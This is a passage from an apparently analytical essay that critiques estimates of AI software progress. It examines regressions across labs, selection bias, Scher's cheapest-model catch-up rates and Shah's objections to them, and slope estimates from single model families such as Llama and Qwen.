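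The compute exponents show a similar difference. If a lab balances parameters and data to minimize loss, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β). Ho and colleagues' values give 0.068 × 0.040/0.108 = 0.025, about half the usual 0.05. They describe their result as roughly one-twentieth, which would match the earlier work, but the formula gives one-fortieth.

Repeating Whitfill's division with comparable quantities gives a rate two to three times slower than 0.90, rather than nine times. A year of better data use lowers the log of the total loss by 0.036 × 0.46 = 0.017. Dividing this by 0.061 and 0.033 per log unit of data (0.00061 and 0.00033 per percent) gives a rate of 0.27 to 0.51 per year.

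But this division again doesn't correct the yearly coefficient. If selection had caused the whole remaining gap, we would have to correct it too. At 10¹¹ tokens, the true rate would then be about 0.1 per year, which happens to be nine times slower than the estimate. At 10¹⁰ tokens, it would be −0.4, which is implausible. So the true rate could still be nine times slower, provided that nearly all of the remaining gap comes from selection and the comparison at 10¹¹ tokens is the right one.

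The two kinds of alternative explanation have different consequences for the estimated rate. If more data really did lower loss less in this sample than in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the fitted exponent would be correct for these models, and the rate could be too. If the regression instead underestimated the effect of data for some reason besides labs' choices, the rate would be too high, just as it would be with selection.

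There is some reason to think that data really does have a smaller effect. More than half of the models in the sample were not transformers, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in small experiments that loss falls more slowly with compute for an older recurrent design than for a modern transformer. The experiments also measured loss on text similar to the training text, while Ho and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. More web text may not help equally with both.

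The choice of test text could also have biased the regression. Ho and colleagues note that early models often trained only on the benchmark's own training text, while later ones used large general collections. Training on text from the same source as the test improves results on it unusually well. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed amount of training data reduced a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. This lowered the natural logarithm of the loss by 0.205. If the exponent of 0.04 applied to the whole loss, a lab would need about 170 times as much data to get the same improvement (e^(0.205/0.04)).

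Suppose that among models of the same date, those with small datasets more often trained on the benchmark's own text. They would do better on the test than the size of their datasets suggests, and more data would seem less useful than it is. In the formula, this looks the same as better software at labs with less data, so δ would be negative. Ho and colleagues consider the overall effect minor because most of the models they studied trained on larger datasets, and they aren't sure of its direction.

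### Errors in the recorded data

Mistakes in the dataset sizes would have the same effect. Suppose that the recorded log data equals the true value plus a random error unrelated to the date or the true value. A model with overstated data then looks less efficient than it is, just as one with overstated compute does, and δ is negative:

δ = −(variance of the error)/(variance of recorded log data after removing its trend)

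If a quarter of the remaining variance were error, δ would be −0.25, and the true rate would be 0.44 instead of 0.90. Random errors in dataset size would therefore make progress look faster than it was, even if all labs had equally good software. This effect adds to the effect of selection, and the limit of about −0.49 applies to the two together. Errors in the loss would matter less. If they are unrelated to date and size, they only make the estimate less precise.

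The sample could contain many such errors. Papers often didn't report how many passes a model made through its training text, and the main equation ignores repetition, so a model trained on a small dataset forty times has the same value of D as one trained on it once. When a paper didn't give the number of passes, the researchers tried to calculate it from the length of training, but they couldn't do so for about 90 models.

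If repetition were the main problem, counting every token a model had read should have raised the data exponent. When Ho and colleagues did this and left out the models with an unknown number of passes, the exponent fell from 0.040 to 0.024. The parameter exponent doubled, from 0.068 to 0.135. The new coefficients imply rates of 0.075/0.024 = 3.1 per year for data and −0.069/0.135 = −0.5 for parameters. These rates are hard to believe individually, since they mean that labs used data 23 times more efficiently each year but parameters less efficiently. The smaller sample may explain much of the change, and the new interval for the data exponent (0.015 to 0.063) includes the old estimate. The check doesn't support the idea that repetition explains the low exponent, but it shows how easily the regression's division of credit among data, parameters and the date can change.

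### A check against known improvements

If the true rate were nine times slower, at 0.11 per year, software progress from 2014 to 2023 would have reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of e^(0.11 × 9) = 2.7. Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and text, which rests on controlled experiments, accounts for roughly a factor of two. Everything else, including the transformer, would then have contributed a further factor of only about 1.3.

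That seems too little. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Translation isn't the same task as predicting text, and researchers tend to pick the most successful innovations for such comparisons. The average model in the sample also didn't adopt each improvement as soon as it appeared. But even a much smaller gain from the transformer would account for all the savings possible at the nine-times-slower rate. At half the published rate, the saving over nine years would be about 75-fold (e^(0.48 × 9)), which is enough to include both improvements. A two-fold overestimate therefore fits the evidence better than a nine-fold one, although the regression alone can't exclude either.

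## What happens when the rate is read from the cheapest model at each capability level?

Researchers can also estimate software progress without a scaling exponent. They pick a capability level, such as a benchmark score, and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Each model that reaches the level with less compute sets a new record, and a straight line fitted to the logs of these records over time gives the yearly fall in compute. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

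Differences between labs can distort the rate even without a scaling exponent, which was the target of Whitfill's objection to the regression. The records on a line usually come from different labs. If an inefficient lab sets the first record and an efficient one sets the next, the line falls even if neither lab has improved.

### Scher's twelve lines

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher published in December 2025, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks. The levels are five points apart, and a model counts towards every level at or below its score.

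| Index level | Records on the line | First to last record | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
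| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6-fold |

Scher gave each level a subjective weight, with zero for the three highest, and averaged the slopes in logs to get 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60. The median of all twelve slopes is 16-fold. Scher also considered earlier research and made an overall guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

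The weighted average depends heavily on level 45. Leaving that level out and keeping the other weights lowers the average from 57-fold to 25-fold, by our calculation. The lines also overlap, because a model that scores 50 counts at every lower level too. Five of the twelve lines end on 10 September 2025, probably with the same model, so the lines provide fewer than twelve independent pieces of evidence.

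Some of the lines start too high because the data on weaker models are incomplete. The lines for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20 all start with GPT-4, which scores 21.5. Weaker models had probably passed the lowest levels earlier with less compute, but they lack either a score or a compute estimate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scores 8.3, but its compute is unknown. The line for level 5 therefore starts at the compute of a much better model, and part of its later fall reflects this high start rather than software progress.

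### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models' capability due to better software, for a given growth in compute. The cheapest-model method measures only catch-up progress.

Frontier progress is harder to measure because no lab had today's compute in 2012. To know how much software has contributed since then, we would need to know what a lab could have achieved with that much compute in 2012. Researchers usually estimate this by training models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolating to today's compute.

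Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because, once a strong model exists, other labs can train on its output (distillation) and know that the capability is achievable. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's survey. That is a 33-fold reduction in compute, but it required BERT to exist. Ho notes in the survey that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a lab reach higher ones with its largest compute budget.

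Progress at the frontier could matter more if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns there. A small software gain would then have the same effect as a very large increase in compute. Scher raises this possibility but isn't sure how strongly returns diminish on practical tasks. A catch-up rate therefore can't simply replace the threefold figure in a forecast of frontier models.

### A standing gap looks like progress

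The formula for software quality, ln q = g(Y − Y₀) + ε, shows how differences between labs affect a line. Here q multiplies compute instead of data. If a capability requires effective compute K, a lab can reach it with

ln C = ln K − g(Y − Y₀) − ε

Suppose that a lab with ε₁ sets a record at date Y₁ and a lab with ε₂ sets a lower one at date Y₂. The rate implied by the two records is

ĝ = g + (ε₂ − ε₁)/(Y₂ − Y₁)

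The scaling exponent is absent, as promised. The error is the gap between the two labs' software, divided by the time between their models.

xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 are an extreme case. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5 on 7 August, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall in a month is equivalent to 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. They give this as an example of how the method can mislead. Epoch AI's newer compute figures, which put the ratio at nearly eight, would raise the annual rate to tens of billions.

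It is much more likely that OpenAI already had better software when Grok 4 came out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made. OpenAI also had time to build an advantage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods developed around September 2024 could reduce pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. Some of GPT-5's advantage was therefore real progress, but drawing a line from Grok 4 to GPT-5 treats all of it as progress made in one month.

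The next table shows our calculation of the same error over longer periods. The true rate is threefold a year, and the lab with the later model has software five times as good as the other lab's at any given date.

| Time between the models | Estimated annual factor |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 730 million |
| 6 months | 75 |
| 1 year | 15 |
| 2 years | 6.7 |
| 5 years | 4.1 |

The error can also go the other way. If the efficient lab reaches the level first, the other lab would need about a year and a half of threefold progress to match its compute, and would set no record until then. But we expect ε₂ to exceed ε₁ more often than not, which makes catch-up look faster than the underlying progress in software. A lab with enough compute can be first to a new capability with mediocre software, but to set a later record it must use less compute than every lab before it, which usually takes very good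 software.

Scher's lines fit this pattern fairly well. The three that last more than two years give rates of 9- to 16-fold, while the six that last about seven to thirteen months give rates of 17- to 30,000-fold. Progress could also have been faster at the higher levels or in more recent years, so the pattern doesn't prove that gaps between labs caused the difference. The rates on the longer lines are still well above threefold.

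The three shortest lines have low rates, but they start on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released its efficient gpt-oss models. A different starting point can change their rates enormously. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 became the first model at level 50, and the rate there rose from twofold to about 3 × 10¹⁶-fold a year. The weighted average barely changed, but only because Scher had given that level no weight.

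### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected in the comments on Scher's analysis that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had driven the results. He thought their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up with models like these and another for catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini, because a combined rate would not describe either case.

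When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Scher also pointed to levels 30, 35 and 40, where rates were 17- to 26-fold without either model. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought that removing two models had changed the weighted average a lot, and preferred the median.

Grok 3 illustrates the problem at level 45, even if it doesn't explain the overall result. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later, and it reached the same level with an estimated tenth or so of Grok 3's compute. Scher agrees that software didn't improve tenfold in that week. But even without Grok 3, the rate at level 45 is about 3,000-fold a year, which still isn't believable.

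Shah also objected more generally that such widely spread results show the method is unreliable. With only the most certain compute estimates, they range from 1.15-fold to 19,000-fold. The method also can't produce a rate below one, since each new record is lower than the last. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to distrust any particular number, which is why the overall guess is 20-fold with a wide interval. We think this is a fair defence of the median, which isn't sensitive to a few extreme lines, but a weaker defence of the 60-fold average.

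They also discussed whether the scores exaggerate progress. Shah argued that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and that test questions increasingly leak into training data. Scher accepted both as important limitations. Shah also argued that newer models more often reason at length before answering, which moves some computation from training to use. Scher considers reasoning a real software improvement and expects the running costs to be small in most cases that matter for catastrophic risk, but Shah thinks those costs matter for economically useful work.

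Two Alibaba models that Scher compared as a check show why running costs matter. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold reduction in training compute, or about 47-fold a year. Both models come from one developer, so a gap between labs can't explain the reduction. But the newer model generated about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model, roughly eleven times the $3.40 for the older one, although prices vary between providers.

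Scher and Shah made similar forecasts despite disagreeing about the method. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 after being trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed to score 65 would be 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall. Shah took into account that DeepSeek's models tend to be more efficient than most, which leaves other labs less room to improve on them. Shah also agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress, but expected the benchmark scores to overstate that progress.

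### More models mean a lower minimum

The lowest cost of reaching a capability level can also fall because more labs are trying. If labs differ in efficiency, the cheapest of a hundred successful attempts will probably cost less than the cheapest of ten, even if all of them happen on the same day.

We can estimate the size of this effect from the 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of model efficiency in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. If efficiency follows a normal distribution in logs, those percentiles are 2.563 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is (ln 41)/2.563 = 1.45.

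Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

expected largest ≈ (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴

The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution falls on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a hundred falls 2.50 below. If the natural log of compute has a standard deviation of 1.45, the difference of 0.96 standard deviations corresponds to a factor of e^(0.96 × 1.45) = 4.0 in compute. Going from ten models to a hundred would therefore cut the expected minimum compute about fourfold without any progress. If that increase took two years, the minimum would halve each year, and true progress of threefold a year would look like sixfold.

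The effect weakens as the number of models grows. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. If the number of attempts at a given capability grew at the same pace, the extra attempts alone would lower the minimum by about 1.4-fold a year. This assumes independent attempts aimed at the same score, but labs copy each other and aim at different things, so the real effect could be smaller.

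Errors in compute estimates have a similar effect. If researchers underestimate a model's compute, it can set a false record for the least compute at its capability level. An overestimate usually doesn't affect the rate unless that model is the first to reach the level. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold because of a few such errors, including in the compute figures for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Including more models creates more chances for these errors.

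### Fifty-fold or eight-thousand-fold

The choice of labs can matter more than the choice of capability level. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing. Among large developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. When they included small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold.

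The regression separates shared progress from differences between developers in the 50-fold case. Shared progress lowered the compute by a factor of 7.5. The developer effects are 0.627 for Google and 1.412 for Nvidia, a difference equivalent to a factor of 10^((1.412 − 0.627)/0.789) = 9.9 in compute. So the switch from Google to Nvidia lowered the compute more than shared progress did. The two factors multiply to 74 rather than 50, mainly because Minitron also scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2. Nvidia's effect is doubtful because some of the compute behind Minitron wasn't counted.

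Developers first passed the 15% level in January 2023, and the sample ends in March 2025. A 50-fold fall over that period averages about sixfold a year, and an 8,000-fold fall averages about 60-fold a year. The same benchmark can support either a moderate rate or Scher's headline figure, depending on which developers are included.

Extra attempts explain little of this 160-fold difference. Under the earlier assumptions, increasing the sample from the 122 models of large developers to all 809 would lower the expected minimum only about 2.4-fold. Efficiency may vary more among small developers, or their models may benefit more from distillation and errors in the recorded compute. Mertens and colleagues mention the 8,000-fold figure without breaking it down, so we can't tell which of these matters most.

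### Older models and longer comparisons

Ho and colleagues tried the same method in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They looked for later models with about the same loss as a well-known reference model and fitted a line to the compute those models used.

| Reference model | Range of loss | Halving time of compute | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7 |
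| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3 |

The rates for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 differ widely even though their ranges of loss overlap. Ho and colleagues didn't rely on this method, partly because the result depended so much on the reference model and partly because few later models had known compute. Their later test with benchmark scores also gave a wide range, from 2- to 400-fold. Still, the 2024 results are far below most of Scher's. They cover only pre-training, leaving out many of the improvements in Scher's sample, and the comparisons start as early as 2019, so a gap between two labs has more time to average out.

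A more recent comparison covers seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that nanochat, a small language model from Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about a 600th of the training cost. The post tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to better use of hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year.

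That breakdown is mostly guesswork, and another model might match GPT-2 with less compute than nanochat. But a rate of 20-fold a year would have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2 more than a billion-fold in seven years. Either catch-up progress has become much faster recently, or the short lines overstate it, or both. Some acceleration is plausible because distillation and reasoning training have grown.

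### How soon can someone match an existing model cheaply?

The method is most useful for predicting when an existing capability will take little compute to reproduce. This matters to governments that want to regulate dangerous models by monitoring large computing clusters. *The Closing Window* warns that they would have to keep lowering the amount of compute that triggers oversight, and that small, unmonitored clusters might eventually be enough to reproduce such models. In the extreme case, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough.

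For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model that uses the least compute does so because of general progress, an unusually good lab, a lucky attempt or distillation. If a model first takes 10²⁶ operations, a steady 16-fold yearly fall would bring the requirement down to 10²⁴ in about 1.7 years. At 60-fold it would take 1.1 years, and at threefold 4.2 years. Someone who used the threefold figure for this question would probably overestimate how much time they have.

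A typical group would need more compute than the lowest amount anyone has needed, and a group without the best lab's methods might need many times more. A recipe based on distillation also requires access to a suitable stronger model. If developers restrict that access, training an equivalent model could still take much more compute than the lowest figure suggests.

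## Can comparing models of one family remove the bias?

Comparing models of one family can remove most of the bias from differences between labs, but the result then depends on a handful of families. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one lab trains with nearly the same algorithms and data. In 2025, two groups used such families to measure the effect of extra compute alone. One group estimated software progress at about 3.5-fold a year and the other at about sixfold. These figures look close even though they are based on quite different estimates of the effect of compute.

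### Splitting the trend with a family's slope

Suppose that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the log of its training compute C:

capability = k ln C + b

The slope k is the effect of compute, and b rises with software quality. All members of a family have nearly the same b, so the line through its small and large models has slope k. Subtracting k ln C from any other model's capability then gives that model's b. The yearly rise in b, divided by k, is the rate of software progress:

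ĝ = (yearly rise in b)/k = h/k − s

Here h is the yearly rise in capability and s is the growth rate of compute. The residual formula is the same as for Ho and colleagues' 2024 regression, except that k no longer comes from comparing labs. If every member of a family has the same ε, a lab's advantage can't be mistaken for an effect of compute.

The method also avoids a flaw in the nine-fold calculation, which replaced the scaling exponent but kept the old coefficient on the date. With this method, a new k changes both the improvement attributed to compute and the remainder attributed to software.

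### Time horizons in the Llama and Qwen families

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied this method in an appendix to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model can complete with 50% success. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

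The researchers estimated the slope from two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and advised giving those results less weight. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The constants absorb any overall difference between the families or the benchmarks.

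The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the constants did not explain (R² = 0.906). This is a good fit, but the 30 points aren't 30 independent observations, because each model appears once for each benchmark. The researchers describe the evidence as coming from only two scale-ups.

At the top of the range, time horizons rose less with compute than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the larger ones have more parameters but no more data. The researchers therefore used the Chinchilla scaling law to calculate each model's loss, and replaced the model's actual compute with the least compute that would reach that loss. This raised R² to 0.949.

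The adjustment is large. We repeated it with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected coefficients, assuming 15 trillion training tokens for each Llama model. The 8-billion-parameter model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, but a well-balanced model could have reached the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³. The 405-billion-parameter model was already close to the best balance. The gap between the two models is 51-fold in actual compute and about 260-fold in adjusted compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, the adjusted gap is only about a hundredfold. A wider gap in compute for the same gap in capability means a flatter slope, so the choice of scaling law affects the estimated rate of software progress.

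The fitted slope was about 0.454, which means that ten times more compute multiplies the time horizon by 10^0.454 = 2.8. The researchers combined it with the growth of time horizons and compute among the non-Chinese models in METR's data and obtained

ĝ = 1.265 per year (95% interval 0.667 to 3.614)

That is 3.5-fold a year, with an interval from 1.9- to 37-fold. We can roughly reconstruct the calculation. Doubling every seven months is a growth rate of 1.19 per year, and dividing that by 0.454 gives 2.62. Subtracting 1.265 leaves 1.35 for compute, or 3.9-fold a year, a little below the usual estimates for frontier models.

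The estimate depends heavily on the slope. It would fall to 2.3-fold a year if the slope were 20% steeper and rise to 6.8-fold if the slope were 20% flatter. A curve also fitted the data better than a straight line (R² = 0.972), which is some evidence that the slope flattens as compute grows. In that case, 0.454 would be too high for the largest models, and software would account for more of their recent gains.

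This estimate has two advantages over the one from 2024. It includes at least some of the gains from post-training, and it measures progress on tasks that people might pay for.

### Capability scores in three generations of Llama

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues applied the method to their combined capability scale. They had enough data on three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average slope was k = 0.168. Among models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. The researchers left out distilled models. The result is

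ĝ = 0.297/0.168 = 1.77 per year, or about sixfold.

The three families give very different answers when used separately.

| Family | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

Each row describes the same frontier models, and only the slope differs. A flatter slope attributes less of the improvement to compute, which increases the yearly rise in b. Dividing by a smaller k then increases the rate further. The full range is 1- to 50-fold, although Epoch AI's 2026 survey lists it as 2- to 50-fold. Epoch AI's short summary of the paper gives the sixfold figure without a range.

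Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope. They are suspicious of it but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. The imbalance between parameters and text can't explain the low slope, because it makes the small models less efficient than the large ones and so should make the slope on actual compute steeper.

They also measured software quality by following the models with the highest b so far instead of the most capable models. This raised the central estimate to ninefold (3- to 40-fold). But record values can rise simply because more labs are trying, as with the cheapest model at each capability level.

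### Similar rates from different slopes

We can compare the slopes of the two studies because Ho and colleagues also fitted a conversion between their scale and time horizons:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

A slope of 0.168 on the capability scale therefore converts to 0.62 in log time horizon (3.69 × 0.168), compared with the 0.454 that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used. The choice of families explains much of this difference. For LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 alone, Ho and colleagues' slopes are 0.12 and 0.15, which convert to 0.44 and 0.55. The studies agree reasonably well about these two families, given that the conversion is approximate (R² = 0.85) and only one of the studies adjusted compute for the balance of parameters and text.

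But the two rates of progress seem to agree less after the conversion. If Whitfill, Snodin and Becker had used a slope of 0.62, our reconstruction would give 1.19/0.62 − 1.35 = 0.56 per year, or 1.8-fold. If Ho and colleagues had used 0.454, which is 0.123 on their scale, they would have found roughly twentyfold progress, as they did with LLaMA 3.1.

The original results are closer together because the studies also measured different trends in capability. Ho and colleagues measured a frontier rising by 0.55 units a year, which converts to a growth rate of 2.0 in time horizon, far above METR's long-run 1.19. Their faster trend offset their steeper slope, so the similarity between 3.5-fold and sixfold is partly a coincidence and doesn't confirm either slope.

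### Why does a regression across labs give twentyfold?

Ho and colleagues also ran an ordinary regression on the same capability scores:

capability = k ln C + b(Y − Y₀)

This regression has one slope for compute and one for the release date, but no term for the lab or the family, so it makes the same common-quality assumption as the 2024 regression. The yearly gain was 0.37 units (0.29 to 0.46), and the implied rate was twentyfold a year (7- to 40-fold).

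Ho and colleagues were mainly concerned, as in 2024, that software and compute had grown together. This problem differs from selection because a strong common trend makes the estimates imprecise but doesn't push them in a particular direction.

The published figures give a slope of 0.37/ln 20 = 0.124. We can compare this with the family average and with a third slope, which the researchers estimated by fitting capability to compute alone, without the date.

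| How the slope was estimated | Slope k | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All models, compute only | 0.22 | 2.7 (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Average of three Llama families | 0.168 | 6 (1 to 50 across families) |
| All models, compute and date | 0.124 | 20 (7 to 40) |

The slope in the top row is almost certainly too steep. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a regression without the date attributes some of the software gains to compute. Ho and colleagues point out this bias themselves.

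If the family average is the true slope, selection could explain why the regression with the date gives a much higher rate. The fitted slope should equal the true one times 1 + δ, so

δ = 0.124/0.168 − 1 = −0.26

The formula for the rate gives nearly the same δ. With ĝ = ln 20 = 3.0, g = 1.77 and compute growing fivefold a year (s = 1.61), δ is (1.77 − 3.0)/(3.0 + 1.61) = −0.27. If δ is −0.26, a model with ten times more compute than another of the same date would have software about half as good (10^−0.26 = 0.55). The rough estimates from the comparisons between labs are also negative. If the 2024 sample had the same δ, its true rate would be 0.42 per year instead of 0.90.

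The result depends heavily on the family average. With LLaMA 2's slope, δ would be −0.38, but with LLaMA 3.1's it would be +0.03, leaving nothing to attribute to selection. Random errors in the compute estimates would also flatten the regression's slope, as would distilled models, which are often small and score well for their recorded compute. The two methods also describe different groups, since the regression follows the average model and the family method follows the frontier. The gap between 6 and 20 is consistent with Whitfill's argument that labs with better software may use less compute, but doesn't establish that they do.

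Two direct comparisons by Ho and colleagues don't settle the matter, because both use models from different labs and so have the problem that the family method was meant to avoid. In the first, they looked for later models that reached a similar capability with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year. In the second, they followed models with similar compute over time and found a median gain of about 0.4 capability units a year. With k = 0.168, that converts to e^(0.4/0.168), or elevenfold a year.

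### Do the small and large models really share the same software?

The method assumes that a lab builds its small models the same way it builds its large ones, but labs have a commercial reason not to. A small model costs less to run, so it can be worth spending extra effort on training it. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models far beyond the point that makes the best use of training compute, to make them cheaper to use. The paper mentions distillation from a larger model as another way to get a good small model.

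These two practices distort the slope in opposite directions. Training a small model on too much text wastes compute, so the larger models look better by comparison, which makes the slope too steep and the estimated rate of software progress too low. Distillation gives the small model capability that its recorded compute doesn't account for, which makes the slope too flat and the estimated rate too high.

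The formula for selection bias also works within a family, with δ describing how software quality changes from the small models to the large ones. Suppose that a model with a tenth of the compute of its larger sibling learned enough from that sibling to match a model with twice its own compute. Then δ is −ln 2/ln 10 = −0.30. With Ho and colleagues' figures, and s at about 1.5, the true rate would be

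1.77 − 0.30 × (1.77 + 1.5) = 0.79 per year

or 2.2-fold instead of sixfold. Modest help from a larger model could therefore make software progress look more than twice as fast as it is.

It is often hard to tell whether a lab gave its small models this kind of help. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker chose Qwen 2.5 partly because they thought it involved minimal distillation. Ho and colleagues could include it only when they stopped excluding distilled models. Adding it barely changed their result, lowering the average slope to 0.1625 and the rate to about fivefold a year. They also thought Meta hadn't distilled the small LLaMA 3.1 models, but labs often don't disclose this. Synthetic text is even harder to account for, because many recent models trained on some of it and outsiders rarely know how much.

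Developers of open model families usually publish the number of parameters and training tokens, so the compute figures for these families are far more reliable than outside estimates for closed models.

### From a few open families to the whole industry

Ho and colleagues take all their main model families from Meta, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker take theirs from Meta and Alibaba. Both studies apply the slope estimated from these families to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If those labs get more out of extra compute than Meta does, the method attributes some of that gain to software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also base their slope partly on a Chinese family but exclude Chinese models from their trend.

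This step is uncertain, since another published slope is much steeper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Epoch AI's work for a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per log unit of compute. The index is a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone scores. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the original scale and 12.8 points above it on the index, so one unit equals about 23 points, and the Llama average of 0.168 equals only 3.8. With the 6.5-point slope, Ho and colleagues' frontier trend would imply software progress of about 1.5-fold a year.

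The slope may also change as software improves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Suppose a new method makes the slope 20% steeper and performs the same as the old one at some small amount of compute. At a hundred times that amount, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100^0.2 = 2.5, and at ten thousand times, by a factor of 6.3. If a lab used the method and increased its training compute fivefold a year, the saving would grow by a factor of 5^0.2 = 1.4 a year without any further innovation.

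Newer families should then have steeper slopes. The Llama slopes rose from 0.18 to 0.20 and then fell to 0.12, which doesn't fit, but three families are too few to rule it out. Ho and colleagues also lacked the data to test whether software progress depends on scale. If it does, a single annual factor can't describe both small and large models.

Even a perfect slope wouldn't remove the effect of a changing mix of labs. The yearly rise in b compares early frontier models with later ones, which different labs may have built. If the labs at the frontier in the last year of a three-year sample had software twice as good as their predecessors' at any given date, this would add (ln 2)/3 = 0.23 per year to the estimate, even though no lab had improved any faster. A forecast of the best available model may include such changes, but an estimate of how fast one lab can improve should exclude them.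 Comparing successive families from the same lab would avoid this effect, but the result would describe only that lab.

### What a separate constant for each lab can remove

Developer fixed effects are a less demanding way to allow for differences between labs, because they require only several models from each lab, which need not belong to one family. The regression gives each lab its own constant. If a lab's software is always twice as good as average, that constant accounts for the whole advantage, and the regression compares the lab's models only with one another.

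Adding a constant for each lab can leave too little to compare. In the earlier example with four models, both labs multiplied their training data by the same factor each year. The constants would leave only the changes within each lab, where loss fell as data and date advanced together. No regression could separate the effect of data from the effect of date. That would require labs that scaled up at different speeds, or that released models of different sizes on the same date, as in a family.

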